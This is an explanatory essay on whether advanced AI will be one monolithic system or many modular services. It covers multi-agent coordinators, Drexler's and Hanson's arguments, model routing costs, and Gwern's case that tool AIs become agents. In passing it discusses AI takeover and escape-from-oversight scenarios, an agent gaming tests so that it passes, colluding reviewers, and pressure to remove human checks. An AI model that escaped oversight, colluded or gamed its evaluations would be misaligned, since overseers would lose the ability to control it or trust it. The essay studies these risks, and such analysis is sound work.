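# Monolithic AI systems, modular alternatives and the risk of a dominant coordinator

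## Monolithic systems, modular systems and coordinators

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could perform any task that people can routinely perform. Many writers assume that it will be a single, very capable system, built by one organisation, that plans and acts in every field. Some theorists instead expect engineers to assemble advanced AI from many limited components, because an all-purpose system would be costly and hard to test, and would do little that the components could not do together. If designers do have good reasons not to build one all-purpose AI, could one system still become dominant?

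A monolithic system is one AI system that does all parts of a broad range of work itself, with a single memory and a single line of decisions. A modular system consists of components with defined tasks, which engineers can build, test and replace separately. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out the modular view at length. Its basic unit is the AI service, a system that performs a bounded task, such as translation, with bounded resources. Drexler argues that enough services together would amount to general intelligence.

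A system can have specialised parts without being modular. Drexler describes a translation network in which a managerial component passes fragments of a sentence to a few small "expert" networks, chosen from a pool of thousands. The experts came to specialise in different aspects of the text during training, but nobody defined their tasks in advance, so nobody could test an expert against a description of its task. The network therefore does not meet the definition of a modular system.

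Most current modular designs use agents as their components. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing actions and reacting to their results. The language model, the trained network that produces text, is one part of an agent. *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes the loop of ordinary software that surrounds the model. The software assembles a context from the state of the task, the agent's memory and a set of rules. The model proposes a next step, and the software checks it against the rules. If the model proposes using a tool, such as a web search, the software runs the tool, writes the result into memory and starts the cycle again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the software reaches its limit on the number of rounds. The model in this design cannot run a tool itself, so whoever writes the loop determines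 what the agent can do.

In a single-agent system, one model instance (a running copy of a model) does all the reasoning. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, point out that such an agent may use many tools and criticise its own drafts and still be one agent, because every step belongs to the same sequence and can draw on the same history. In a multi-agent system, several instances exchange messages. Each receives only a compressed version of what the others have found, and Kim and colleagues call the resulting overhead a "coordination tax". A single-agent system need not be monolithic, because a narrow one can serve as a component of a larger system.

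### The financial report

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) imagine a group of agents producing a financial analysis. Agent A asks Agent B, which has a search tool, to find market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses these figures and the market context to analyse trends. Agent A then combines everything into a coherent summary. The group can do financial analysis even though no single agent in it can. Tomašev and colleagues think that much broader abilities could arise in the same way, and they use the term "patchwork AGI" for general ability that arises from a network of agents none of which has it alone.

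Agent A is the coordinator, the component that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. Engineers often call it an orchestrator. B, C and D are worker agents, which carry out the parts A assigns. A differs from its workers in the information it holds and the choices it makes, and it need not be better than they are at searching, reading or coding. Suppose a company restated last year's revenue in its latest filing, and D's trend line jumps as a result. C extracted the figure correctly, and D correctly analysed what it received. A must decide whether to report the jump or send C back to the filings, because the decision depends on what the report is for, and only A needs to have been told that.

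Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the same division in more detail in a working product, the research feature of its AI model Claude, as it stood in 2025. The lead agent receives the user's query, develops a plan and saves it to a separate memory, because the system cuts off the lead's working text once it grows too long. The lead then creates subagents and writes each one instructions that cover the objective, the output format, which tools and sources to use, and the limits of the task. When the findings come back, the lead decides whether to stop or request more searches. The results depend heavily on the lead's instructions. In early versions, the lead sometimes gave only a short instruction, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. In one such case, a subagent explored the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on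 2025 supply chains. The subagents could not coordinate among themselves, so the lead had to prevent the overlap.

The coordinator's advantage has limits, though. In Anthropic's design, the subagents read and filter the search results, and the lead agent works from what they return. The lead also could not redirect a subagent mid-search; it had to wait for the whole set to finish. Such a coordinator has more information than its workers about the overall task but less about the source material, so a worker that leaves out something important can mislead it.

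Coordinators also differ in how they divide the same work. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares two lead agents, one running on OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and the other on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on the task of building 50 web applications. The experimenters gave both leads the same short instruction to split the work, delegate the parts, and then integrate and verify the result, but prescribed neither of the approaches they took. The GPT lead handed parts of the application to parallel subagents within the first minutes and tested the outcome itself. The Claude lead usually began by writing a shared contract for how the parts would fit together, then sent out successive rounds of builders and testers.

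### Four ways to arrange several agents

Not every group of agents has a coordinator. Kim and colleagues describe an agent system by its members, the environment they share, the channels along which they can send messages, and the policy that governs how their work comes together. They compare four arrangements:

- In an independent arrangement, the agents work without any contact, and a final step joins their outputs together without comparing them.
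- In a centralised arrangement, a coordinator exchanges messages with every worker, and the workers exchange none with one another.
- In a decentralised arrangement, every agent can send messages to every other, and the group reaches a consensus through rounds of debate.
- In a hybrid arrangement, a coordinator directs the work, and the workers can also exchange a limited number of messages directly.

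Claude's research feature is centralised. The teams that Vals AI tested were too: a lead agent could run up to five subagents at once, and subagents could not create their own. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a documentation page for its software-development tool Antigravity, describes a system closer to the decentralised form, in which named agents split a task and coordinate on a shared message board, but a central verifier checks their work. Tomašev and colleagues think that a patchwork AGI might also work without a central coordinator, if agents could discover one another's skills and borrow or buy the ones they lacked.

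In this scheme, communication is the passing of messages, and coordination is the direction of what the agents do. A debate among equals does both. In a centralised system, the workers communicate their findings, but only the coordinator directs the work, and how much authority this gives it depends on settings the designer chooses. Kim and colleagues list four: how the coordinator combines the workers' outputs, whether it can override a worker's decision, whether memory persists between rounds, and what ends the work. A coordinator that only counts its workers' votes has very little discretion, while one that can overrule any worker, keeps a memory of every earlier round and decides when the result is good enough has a lot. People who worry about coordinators usually have the second kind in mind.

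The arrangements also need different amounts of computation. If each agent takes up to *k* steps, a single agent makes roughly *k* calls to its model, and *n* independent agents make roughly *nk*. A system in which a coordinator directs *n* workers through *r* rounds makes about *rnk* calls, plus about *r* by the coordinator itself, and a debate of *d* rounds among *n* agents takes about *dnk*. Whether the extra calls improve the results depends on the task. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, centralised teams did far better than a single agent at financial analysis and far worse at a planning game.

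### The model, the system and the owner

"One AI" may refer to a trained model, a system built from it, or the organisation that controls the system. There can be one of any of these and several of the others.

Copying makes this possible. As Drexler notes, a developer can train and run a given AI architecture any number of times and put the copies to very different uses. In Vals AI's tests, for example, up to six agents, including the lead, worked on an application at the same time, but each team ran on a single company's model, from either OpenAI or Anthropic. The research system that Anthropic evaluated in 2025 combined two models, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, but Anthropic had made both. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives another example in xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents in parallel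 on the same task.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. Many firms may build their own systems on a single open-weight model, and the original developer need not control any of them. In a patchwork AGI, by contrast, agents from many owners might work together so closely that they amounted to one capable system.

A shared model does not guarantee a shared aim either. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of agents will have fewer internal conflicts if all of them are copies of one base model. That seems plausible for dispositions that come from training, but users can still give the copies conflicting tasks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment prompted by something the company had seen in real use. In each episode, the researchers told three instances of the same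 Claude model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different target language. These assignments were incompatible, and at first the instances had no information about each other. They worked for four hours.

Drexler writes that organisational centralisation and the architecture of AI research tasks are "only loosely coupled". If progress accelerates steeply and depends on private tools, wide gaps could open between competing groups, and strong capabilities would in effect be centralised in the leading group. That group would not need to merge its many research tasks into one large system to gain its lead.

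Drexler made the remark about the automation of AI research, but extending it to AI products in general seems safe, since a company can own every component of a modular system just as it can own a monolithic one. If so, the reasons against building an all-purpose AI do not by themselves rule out dominance. These reasons concern architecture, and they could all hold even if one firm owned every service, or if customers could reach the services only through one firm's coordinator. Architecture still has some effect on dominance. Where components have published interfaces, a customer can replace one supplier's part with another's, which nobody can do with the inside of a monolithic system. How much protection this gives is partly an empirical question.

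### Singletons, capability and power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "singleton" for the most extreme form of dominance. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with only one decision-making agency at its top level. That agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be a singleton. A superintelligent machine would be one if nobody else were powerful enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. Even a moral code could qualify if it had spread to everyone, enforced itself and coordinated behaviour across the whole world. A world government would not qualify, however, if there were independent space colonies within its reach.

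Bostrom states that a singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democratic state does. Whether a world is a singleton depends on who makes decisions at the top, not on how its AI systems are built. A world that ran on thousands of modular services could be a singleton, but a world with three rival monolithic systems, each able to hold off the other two, would not be.

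Dominance can also fall well short of a singleton, and concentration of capability differs from concentration of power. Capability is concentrated when most useful AI ability lies in one system, or when people can reach that ability only through one system. Power is concentrated when a few people can decide for many others without an effective check. If a single AI system did most of a country's skilled work under a public body whose decisions the courts could reverse and whose directors the voters could remove, capability would be highly concentrated but power would not. Conversely, if a government faced no courts or elections and rented ordinary surveillance tools from a dozen competing firms, a handful of officials could decide for everyone else even though no one system held most of the AI ability. Concentrated capability would probably make power easier to concentrate, because whoever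 controlled the only capable system could threaten to withhold it. Whether the threat worked would depend on how well courts, legislatures or rival suppliers could counter it.

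## The case that designers have little reason to build a single dominant system

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that developers have surprisingly weak practical reasons to build an "AGI agent", by which he means a single opaque system that modifies itself to become more capable and is apt to pursue its own goals in the wider world. This category is narrower than monolithic systems in general. Many people regard AGI as all but unavoidable, he writes, because they think that self-improving AI will almost inevitably become a general agent, or that such an agent would be too valuable to resist. He rejects both reasons. He contrasts this agent with comprehensive AI services, a growing pool of services that together could do whatever the agent could do.

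### Why buyers would not need an all-purpose agent

The argument starts from the services people pay for, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem. People judge an AI product by its scope, quality, reliability and cost. Drexler grants that scientific curiosity and old ambitions will lead some people towards open-ended, self-directed agents. He thinks military competition, economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare are stronger motives, and that none of them in itself requires such an agent. A monolithic system could also provide these services, so this premise doesn't settle the choice of architecture. It does shift the burden of proof to those who want to build the agent, who have to name a service that buyers could not get without it.

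No single service needs every competence. A system that designs spacecraft, for example, does not need to know how to talk to patients. The market as a whole needs a way to add competences when somebody wants a new service. Drexler compares this with the division of labour in a company that runs a chemical plant, which employs experts in organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. These experts can train in parallel because little in one field depends on the others, and merging their daily work would bring little benefit. Somebody has to manage the whole plant, but that job overlaps only slightly with what the chemists know. A single undivided system trained to do all this work would have to reproduce these divisions internally, where nobody could inspect them.

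This step in the argument is weakest where tasks have a lot in common. Almost every job requires language, some understanding of how physical objects behave and a sense of what the client would find acceptable. Drexler himself mentions this kind of shared knowledge. The larger the shared part, the more a developer saves by training it once and using it everywhere.

Supporters of the AGI agent can reply that it would improve itself, and so could acquire any competence without waiting for engineers. Drexler answers that a system able to turn itself into a better one must already be good at AI development, which means working out what a new component should do, designing it, testing it, deploying it and upgrading it based on experience. Its developers will have worked with weaker predecessors and will know how to apply them to particular jobs, so they can use the new skills to produce a translation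 or planning service directly. The development system can stay in the laboratory as a tool while customers receive the product. Drexler sees no gain in combining the two in a self-improving agent. He also denies that the agent is the simpler design, because its self-improvement would have to include, hidden from view, everything that an automated research department does.

Self-driving cars are agents, but their learning can happen elsewhere. Manufacturers can pool the experience of a whole fleet, train centrally, test the new software and send it to every car. With *N* cars, the fleet gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one car would need, and each car bears 1/*N* of the training cost. The example supports Drexler's point that capable agents need not improve themselves. But the manufacturer with the largest fleet learns fastest, which is a reason to expect concentration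 among owners even where no individual system is dominant.

### Testing, reuse and review

Engineers have practical reasons to build with separate components. They can test a vision component on its own and reuse it in the next product. They can also decide what information each component receives, whether it retains any of it and how much computation it may use. Drexler gives the example of a model that predicts what people would approve of. If engineers test it alone, they can judge from its answers how well it predicts. If the same ability is part of an agent with its own goals, the agent may give good answers only because it has a reason to pass the test. Drexler adds that training a component hard for a bounded task makes it narrower, because any computation it spends on other things, including plans for world domination, is wasted.

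A modular design also allows independent review. Engineers developing complex systems commonly compare several proposals, submit them to outside reviewers and ask a hostile team to look for faults. Separate AI systems could do each of these jobs as long as they do not collude, and Drexler thinks designers can readily prevent collusion.

Unlike the earlier steps in the argument, these benefits give a developer a positive reason to avoid a monolith. The strength of that reason depends on the customer. An airline or a hospital will pay for a component that engineers can certify, while someone who wants a draft email probably won't ask how the system works inside. However, Drexler warns that services which pass their individual tests might develop unintended agent-like behaviour when coupled, and he calls for further study of the conditions under which this happens.

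Medical research is a harder case for the argument because its goal is so broad. Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, described a superintelligent system told to cure cancer and pointed out that the instruction does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Drexler replies that nobody running such research would assign it as a single task. Some systems would model biological processes, others would run experiments, and others would compare proposals for funding. Law and institutional rules already require human oversight of clinical work, so a system that escaped oversight would fail to meet the requirements of the task.

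*How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes Peter McCluskey, a reviewer of the report who was only mildly persuaded. McCluskey thought that if people had to check each subtask, the cancer cure would arrive later than it would from a unified agent, perhaps by hours or months. He could not think of a realistic case where the delay would create a strong incentive to use the agent, but he found the cancer example close enough to be unsettling. His worry seems right for any field where rivals race, since a delay of months matters more to a developer who expects a competitor to skip the checks.

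### Who makes the strategic decisions

If AI systems decide faster and better than people, competition might force governments and boards to hand over control, and the system that received it would become dominant whatever its architecture. Drexler accepts this for tactical decisions, where a missile-defence system or a trading program that waited for human approval would lose. In strategy, he argues, the quality of a plan matters more than the speed of choosing it. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader under time pressure can choose quickly from them. American planners, for example, have revised nuclear strategy over decades, yet the strategy allows for an immediate response. Handing over the final strategic choice would therefore bring a growing risk for a shrinking benefit, and Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority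 unless more powerful people force them out.

The prediction about leaders' motives is plausible, but it concerns their formal authority, and a president who always chooses from one system's list of options may have little real control. Drexler proposes that advisory systems should state the costs, benefits and risks of each option without trying to win acceptance for it, though he admits that competition may still favour advice that appeals to the client for bad reasons. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds a safeguard in which several competing models draw up plans, others criticise them, people choose, and specialised systems with fixed authority and resources carry out the parts. That would make the leader less dependent on any one adviser, but it would not protect anyone else from a leader who faced no effective check.

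### Drexler's own limits and his revision of 2023

Drexler allowed that someone might still build AGI agents. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. A pool of services that can develop any AI system can also develop a dangerous agent, so it lowers the barrier to building one. Because many people want to build AGI, he thought somebody probably would unless others actively prevented it. He left open what policy should do if fast progress with private tools put one group far ahead. Governments might prefer a central developer because it is easier to control, or they might divide complementary capabilities among organisations so that each depends on the others and has to be open with them.

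The report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Drexler observed that the networks for recognising faces, translating and playing Go were all distinct, and thought it would be surprising if one architecture were best for all these tasks. He also found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. That is easier to imagine now that one language model can translate, summarise documents, answer medical questions and write code.

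Drexler revisited the report in 2023 and conceded that he had expected specialised systems to provide the specialised services. He accepted that language models show how one system can have very broad abilities, which significantly, though not decisively, weakens his argument from complexity. He also thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had believed, and he now expected developers to build them even though the spread of services had made them less valuable. He kept the rest of the report's model. A general system is easy to adapt to a narrow role through further training or instructions, so generality can serve specialisation. AI models can also work without learning as they go, which fits his separation of development from use. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable or safer than a structure of task-focused ones.

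The revision weakens the original argument more than Drexler's summary of it suggests. A model that stays fixed after training and does a broad range of work is monolithic in some uses, but it is not the self-modifying agent he argued against, and most of his points about self-improvement do not apply to it. When developers turn such a model into many services, the services share a maker and perhaps the same flaws. Engineers can still test each one separately, but a service that reviews the work of another built on the same model is less independent than Drexler had in mind in his 2019 report. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) credits him with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of services rather than as one inscrutable agent. That has held up well as a description of how people use AI, but less well as a description of what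 the services consist of.

Drexler has since made a new argument for specialised models, based on the computation needed for training. This is roughly proportional to the number of parameters *N* multiplied by the amount of training text. Developers who use computation efficiently increase the text in proportion to *N*, so the computation grows with *N*². In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he calculates that the computation needed to train one model of 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models of 50 billion, which together would have ten times as many parameters as the large one. The same amount could train 10,000 models of 5 billion parameters, which would have a hundred times as many in total. Each small model would also take much less computation to run.

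By this reasoning, specialist models should already have taken over, and Drexler explains why they had not. Building one requires people who can decide where it is worth having, collect its training data and judge its output. For cardiology, those people work in hospitals rather than AI companies. Capital has been easier to obtain than this knowledge and coordination, so companies trained general models on everything. Drexler expects AI assistance to remove both the knowledge and coordination obstacles.

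The calculation has two further problems. Each specialist must learn language and basic facts about the world before it can learn cardiology, so the 100 models would store much of the same knowledge 100 times. They would also need more text. If each uses a tenth as much as the large model, together they use ten times as much, and it has to be different text if they are to learn different things. Adapting small models from a large one avoids some of this extra training, but somebody must first train the large one.

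### Hanson on lumps of innovation and lumps of work

Hanson reached a similar conclusion from the history of innovation. He argues that most of innovation's value comes from many small improvements, which different teams find at different times and others can copy or match. He therefore doubts that one small AI project will improve itself so fast that it leaves the rest of the world behind. The project would have to find an unusually large advance that nobody else had, and he argues that such advances are rare.

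Hanson has also suggested a way to check whether AI is an exception. If its advances came in larger lumps than those of other fields, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. In most disciplines, citations have nearly the same distribution once they are divided by the field's average, and he expected machine learning to fit this pattern. The test is indirect, and he noted that citations might reflect an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. Even small advances can have an abrupt joint effect. The improvements that led to the first atomic bomb added nothing to any weapon's explosive yield until the last ones were in place.

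Hanson points out that Drexler's argument concerns a different kind of lump. Drexler asks whether the work itself comes in large lumps, meaning sets of tasks that separate services would do much less efficiently. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo expect those lumps to be large.

Hanson's argument that innovations are small and Drexler's argument that the work divides easily bear on different outcomes. If innovations are small but the work can't be divided, several developers would each have an all-purpose system, and the systems would be about equally good. If the work divides easily but one laboratory makes an enormous discovery, that laboratory would own the best version of every service without ever building a monolith. A single monolithic system pulls far ahead only if the innovation is large and the work can't be divided, so either argument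 would be enough to rule it out. Only Hanson's argument counts against a dominant owner. The two men also differ most on this point, because Drexler leaves room for one group to pull far ahead and Hanson thinks that unlikely.

Hanson supports his view by comparing AI systems to firms. Marx and Engels expected a single monopolist to take over each industry, but most scholars today do not think that unregulated firms would grow that large. Economists have found that a firm tends to make a part itself, rather than buy it, when the work needs close coordination with the firm's central decisions or when a contract with an outside supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson concludes that anyone who fears very large AI suppliers should start with the rules that favour large technology firms, such as regulations with fixed compliance costs and taxes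 on trade between firms but not within them.

The comparison with firms is useful, but it may understate how far AI systems can grow. The difficulty of managing people is part of what limits a firm's size. As Tomašev and colleagues note, AI agents can exchange messages very quickly, be copies of one model, and all deal directly with a single coordinator, so they need fewer layers of management. A general model is also expensive to train, but its owner can spread that cost over every task it performs, which is a standard reason for an industry to have few firms.

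### The patchwork hypothesis and the price of a frontier model

Tomašev and colleagues take the modular view further than Drexler, who describes what engineers could sensibly build. They argue that general ability may first appear in a network of agents that nobody designed as a whole. Their starting point is that current models are uneven and can solve research-level problems but then fail at something trivial. The software around a model adds to this unevenness. For example, a loop of steps written for legal work makes an agent better at that work and may make it worse at other things. Agents therefore come to specialise even when their models are general. If they can also delegate to one another, the network can overcome the limits of individual agents, such as the amount of text a model can consider at once.

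For this to happen, agents must be able to find and call one another. Tomašev and colleagues think common standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent may matter at least as much as the agents' own skills. The network will stay sparse as long as it is expensive to connect agents and put them to work. If the cost falls to almost nothing, adoption could be very fast, and a better coordinator might then suddenly turn a collection of mediocre agents into a general system. This might not be obvious, because nobody can give the usual tests to a system with no clear boundary. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects.

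Part of this case is now weaker. In December 2025, its proponents could still cite evidence that most models failed at software tasks that take a person three hours, but the leading agents now complete far longer ones. As single agents become more capable, fewer tasks require a combination of systems. That leaves the argument from cost, which does not depend on the large model having any shortcomings.

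Tomašev and colleagues argue that frontier models, the most capable available, are far too expensive for the great majority of tasks. Businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. This demand supports a market of specialised agents, and progress then consists largely of finding better ways to direct work among them. The simplest tool for this is a router, which assigns each incoming task to a model. A router is a very limited coordinator because it does not divide tasks or combine results.

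An example with invented prices shows how much can be at stake. Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks and the large model charges $0.20 for each, so that the whole batch costs $200. Suppose also that a small model can do 900 of them equally well for $0.01 each. If a router sends those 900 to the small model, they cost $9, the other 100 cost $20 on the large model, and the company pays $29 in all. In general, if a share *s* of the tasks goes to the small model, the average price is

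*s* × (small price) + (1 − *s*) × (large price),

which here is 0.9 × $0.01 + 0.1 × $0.20, or $0.029 per task.

The saving of $171 depends on the router choosing well. If each mistake costs the company $10 to fix, 18 wrong assignments would cancel the saving. It also depends on the price of the large model. At $0.02 per task, the batch would cost $20 without a router and $11 with one, and a $9 saving may not justify running two models. Tomašev and colleagues foresee this case and reply that a specialist might still be slightly cheaper. That is true, but it gives the company a much weaker reason to run both models.

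In the same example, the large model does a tenth of the tasks, but its owner receives $20 of the $29 spent, more than two thirds. If no other model can do those 100 tasks, the company depends on that owner as much as before.

In 2019, Drexler sketched one way for a router to find the right service for a task. A neural network converts the description of each task and each service into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions receive similar vectors. The system scales the vectors to length one, takes the inner product of the task's vector with each service's vector, and sends the task to the service with the highest value. The value is close to 0 for unrelated items and close to 1 for a near match. Drexler pictures the services as tiles that cover a space of possible tasks. A gap between tiles is a task for which nobody has built a service. A service that develops new services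 is a very large tile, but it takes a long time to deliver.

### What routers do in practice

Measured savings are smaller than those in the invented example but still large. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) collects results from several systems. One, RouteLLM, cut costs by a factor of about 3.66 on a conversation test while keeping about 95% of GPT-4's score, GPT-4 being the large model in the experiment. At the same setting, it kept only about 87% on school mathematics problems and also saved less. Another, Hybrid LLM, sent 40% of queries to the smaller of two models. It lost no measurable quality when the two models were closely related, and 2.9% when they came from different companies. All these models are several generations old, so the figures are better evidence that routing can work than of how much it saves today.

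A router may not choose a cheaper model even when that model is good enough. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) studied routers on RouterBench, a collection of queries with recorded answers and costs for 11 models. It compared them with an ideal router that is told in advance how well each model will answer and picks the cheapest of the best. The ideal router used GPT-4, the strongest model, for fewer than 20% of the queries. Several real routers sent almost all the queries to GPT-4 once the budget allowed. At the invented prices, sending 20% of queries to the large model would give the company a bill of $48, and sending all of them would bring it back to $200.

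Lai and colleagues traced the waste to two conditions. First, models with different prices gave equally good answers to 94.7% of RouterBench queries. Second, when a cheap and an expensive model were equally good, one common type of router favored the expensive one 97.6% of the time. A router scores each model on each query, and that score can be split into the model's average over all queries and a remainder specific to that query. The bias remained when the researchers kept only the averages and vanished when they kept only the remainders. The router had learned that the expensive model was better in general and favored it even on queries where the cheaper one was just as good. They then trained a router to favor the cheaper model whenever the answers were about equally good, and it spent money more efficiently without losing much quality. Engineers who want to reduce costs can therefore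 correct the fault.

How often a small model is good enough also depends on how small a difference in quality matters to the buyer. On MixInstruct, a set of queries with finely graded scores, Lai and colleagues found equally good models at different prices for only 0.5% of queries when they required an exact tie. When they ignored score differences of up to 0.02, the figure rose to 44.4%. A buyer who wants the best answer, however slight the difference, will choose the strongest model nearly every time. This matters most in competitive work such as trading or litigation, where a slight advantage can decide the outcome.

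The large model may not be the more expensive choice. *R2-Router* (2026) points out that the price of an answer depends on its length, whereas earlier routers assumed a single fixed price per query for each model. A powerful model told to be brief can give a better answer than a weaker one for less money. A router that took length into account matched the quality of earlier routers at a fifth to a quarter of the cost. This supports routing but weakens the case for specialists, because part of the saving comes from sending more work to the strongest models.

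### Unnecessary, or unlikely?

Most of these arguments, if they succeed, show that nobody needs a monolithic system, but they do not show that nobody will build one. The points that buyers want services and that no service needs every skill remove a reason to build a monolith but give no reason against it. Automated research can supply new abilities without a self-improving agent, but it does not stop anyone from making one. The point about leaders concerns what they would let such a system decide once it existed. Only the advantages of testing and the cost of running a large model discourage a builder. They make a monolith less profitable in some markets, and a developer with enough money can ignore them.

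Cheap specialist models are a reason not to give a large model all the work, but they don't explain why it wouldn't exist. In the example with 1,000 tasks, somebody has already trained the large model, and the company still needs it for the 100 hardest tasks. If developers make the small models by adapting the large one, the small models' success may even help to pay for it.

Drexler would probably accept much of this. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* stresses that he does not regard agentic systems as impossible, and in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he writes that unified agents "may be developed", though he points out that today's AI is a pool of models in thousands of roles. His stronger claim is about timing. He expects that by the time anyone builds a superintelligent agent, other people will have, or could easily have, services of similar ability for advice and security.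 The agent could then not outwit or overpower them as it could if it alone were superintelligent. This answers the fear of a dominant system better than his arguments about incentives do, because it holds even if vanity leads someone to build a monolithic system.

This depends on many parties having those services when the agent arrives. If one company owned the best of them, its rivals would have little to defend themselves with, and Drexler's remark about private tools describes how that could happen. Tomašev and colleagues recommend rules, rather than reliance on the market, to stop any agent, coordinator or owner from gaining an outsized share of power and computing resources.

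## The case that a single general system will win anyway

Drexler's critics accept much of his picture of the near future. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the report with Drexler over several months, thought that AI services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly all of them. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he says the services model may describe the early steps towards AGI well, but that it is a worse description of the period that worries him most. He expects unified agents to overtake the services eventually, because they would have a more efficient internal structure and would work harder at improving themselves. If he is right, the services that Drexler counts on to contain a dangerous agent would protect people only for a while.

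### Advice and action

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, once proposed that advanced AI should work like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. He called such a system a tool, as distinct from an agent, which makes the same calculation and then carries out the action itself. He thought a very capable tool would be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent.

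The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose. People do not want directions for their own sake; they want to be at their destination without having to drive. A person who must approve each step also slows the process down, and this matters more as the machine improves. Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the total time and the machine's part becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

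1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*),

which can never exceed 1/*h*. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement in the software can make the system more than twice as fast.

Suppose an AI system takes nine hours to prepare a report and a person takes one hour to check it. Dropping the check would save a tenth of the total time. If the system becomes ten times as fast, the report takes 0.9 hours and the check still takes one. Dropping the check would then save more than half the total time, though the check is as useful as before.

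People can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", where human players compete with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters left most of the play to the program and chose among its suggestions. Gwern writes that from about 2007, wins came increasingly from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, and people came to contribute mainly by preparing openings.

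Ngo applies the same reasoning to the top of a company. If one AI system gives strategic advice and another carries it out, and a chief executive cannot improve on either, the company has no reason to keep one. Ngo expects the narrow systems to consolidate into a single system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

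Drexler's main reply is that speed matters in tactics and much less in strategy. He also distinguishes between participating in automated research, guiding it by setting aims and judging results, and monitoring it for danger. Only participation makes each decision wait for a person, so research could run at full speed while people guide and monitor it. This is a good answer to Amdahl's law for basic research, whose products do not affect the world until somebody applies them, and Drexler limits it to that case. A trading system or a weapon acts on the world at once, so a monitor may notice a mistake too late to prevent harm.

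Unlike most strategic work, chess games end quickly with a clear winner, so players could find out when human judgement had become a handicap. A company makes few large strategic decisions, and their results take years to appear. Directors might therefore keep a useless chief executive for a long time, or dismiss a useful one because a competitor had dismissed its own. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may delay the change, but thinks the commercial pressure will persist.

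That pressure has been strong. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. But a company could remove every person from a system and still build it from separate agents with bounded tasks. Gwern's economic argument counts against requiring human approval of each step, but it doesn't determine which architecture to use.

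### Learning by choosing

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. For example, a model might have to find the cut-off between two categories on a scale from 0 to 1, given the correct category of some points. If the points are random, the number it needs to locate the cut-off to within a distance ε grows in proportion to 1/ε. If the model chooses the points, it can pick the middle of the remaining range each time and halve its uncertainty, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε) points. For an ε of 0.001, that means about ten points rather than roughly a thousand. The gains are usually smaller in real problems, but the choice of examples still matters. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat learns more from another cat than from another dog.

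Second, a network can choose how to use its computation, concentrating on the informative parts of its input and working longer on hard questions than on easy ones. Third, it can choose what experience to learn from. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, reached professional strength by learning to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman only when it played against itself and reached positions that no human game had contained. For some skills, a fixed collection of examples may be useless. A robot arm that moves at random will probably never grip anything, so a record of its movements would contain no success to learn from. An arm that tries its best sequence, observes the result and tries again can make progress.

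These methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards. Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so the best agent can match the best tool where acting does not help and beat it where acting does. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and that it runs long enough to make up for what it loses by exploring. Gwern acknowledges that systems with more choices are harder to build and can take far more computation to train, which the proof does not account for, but he expects them to be better in the end.

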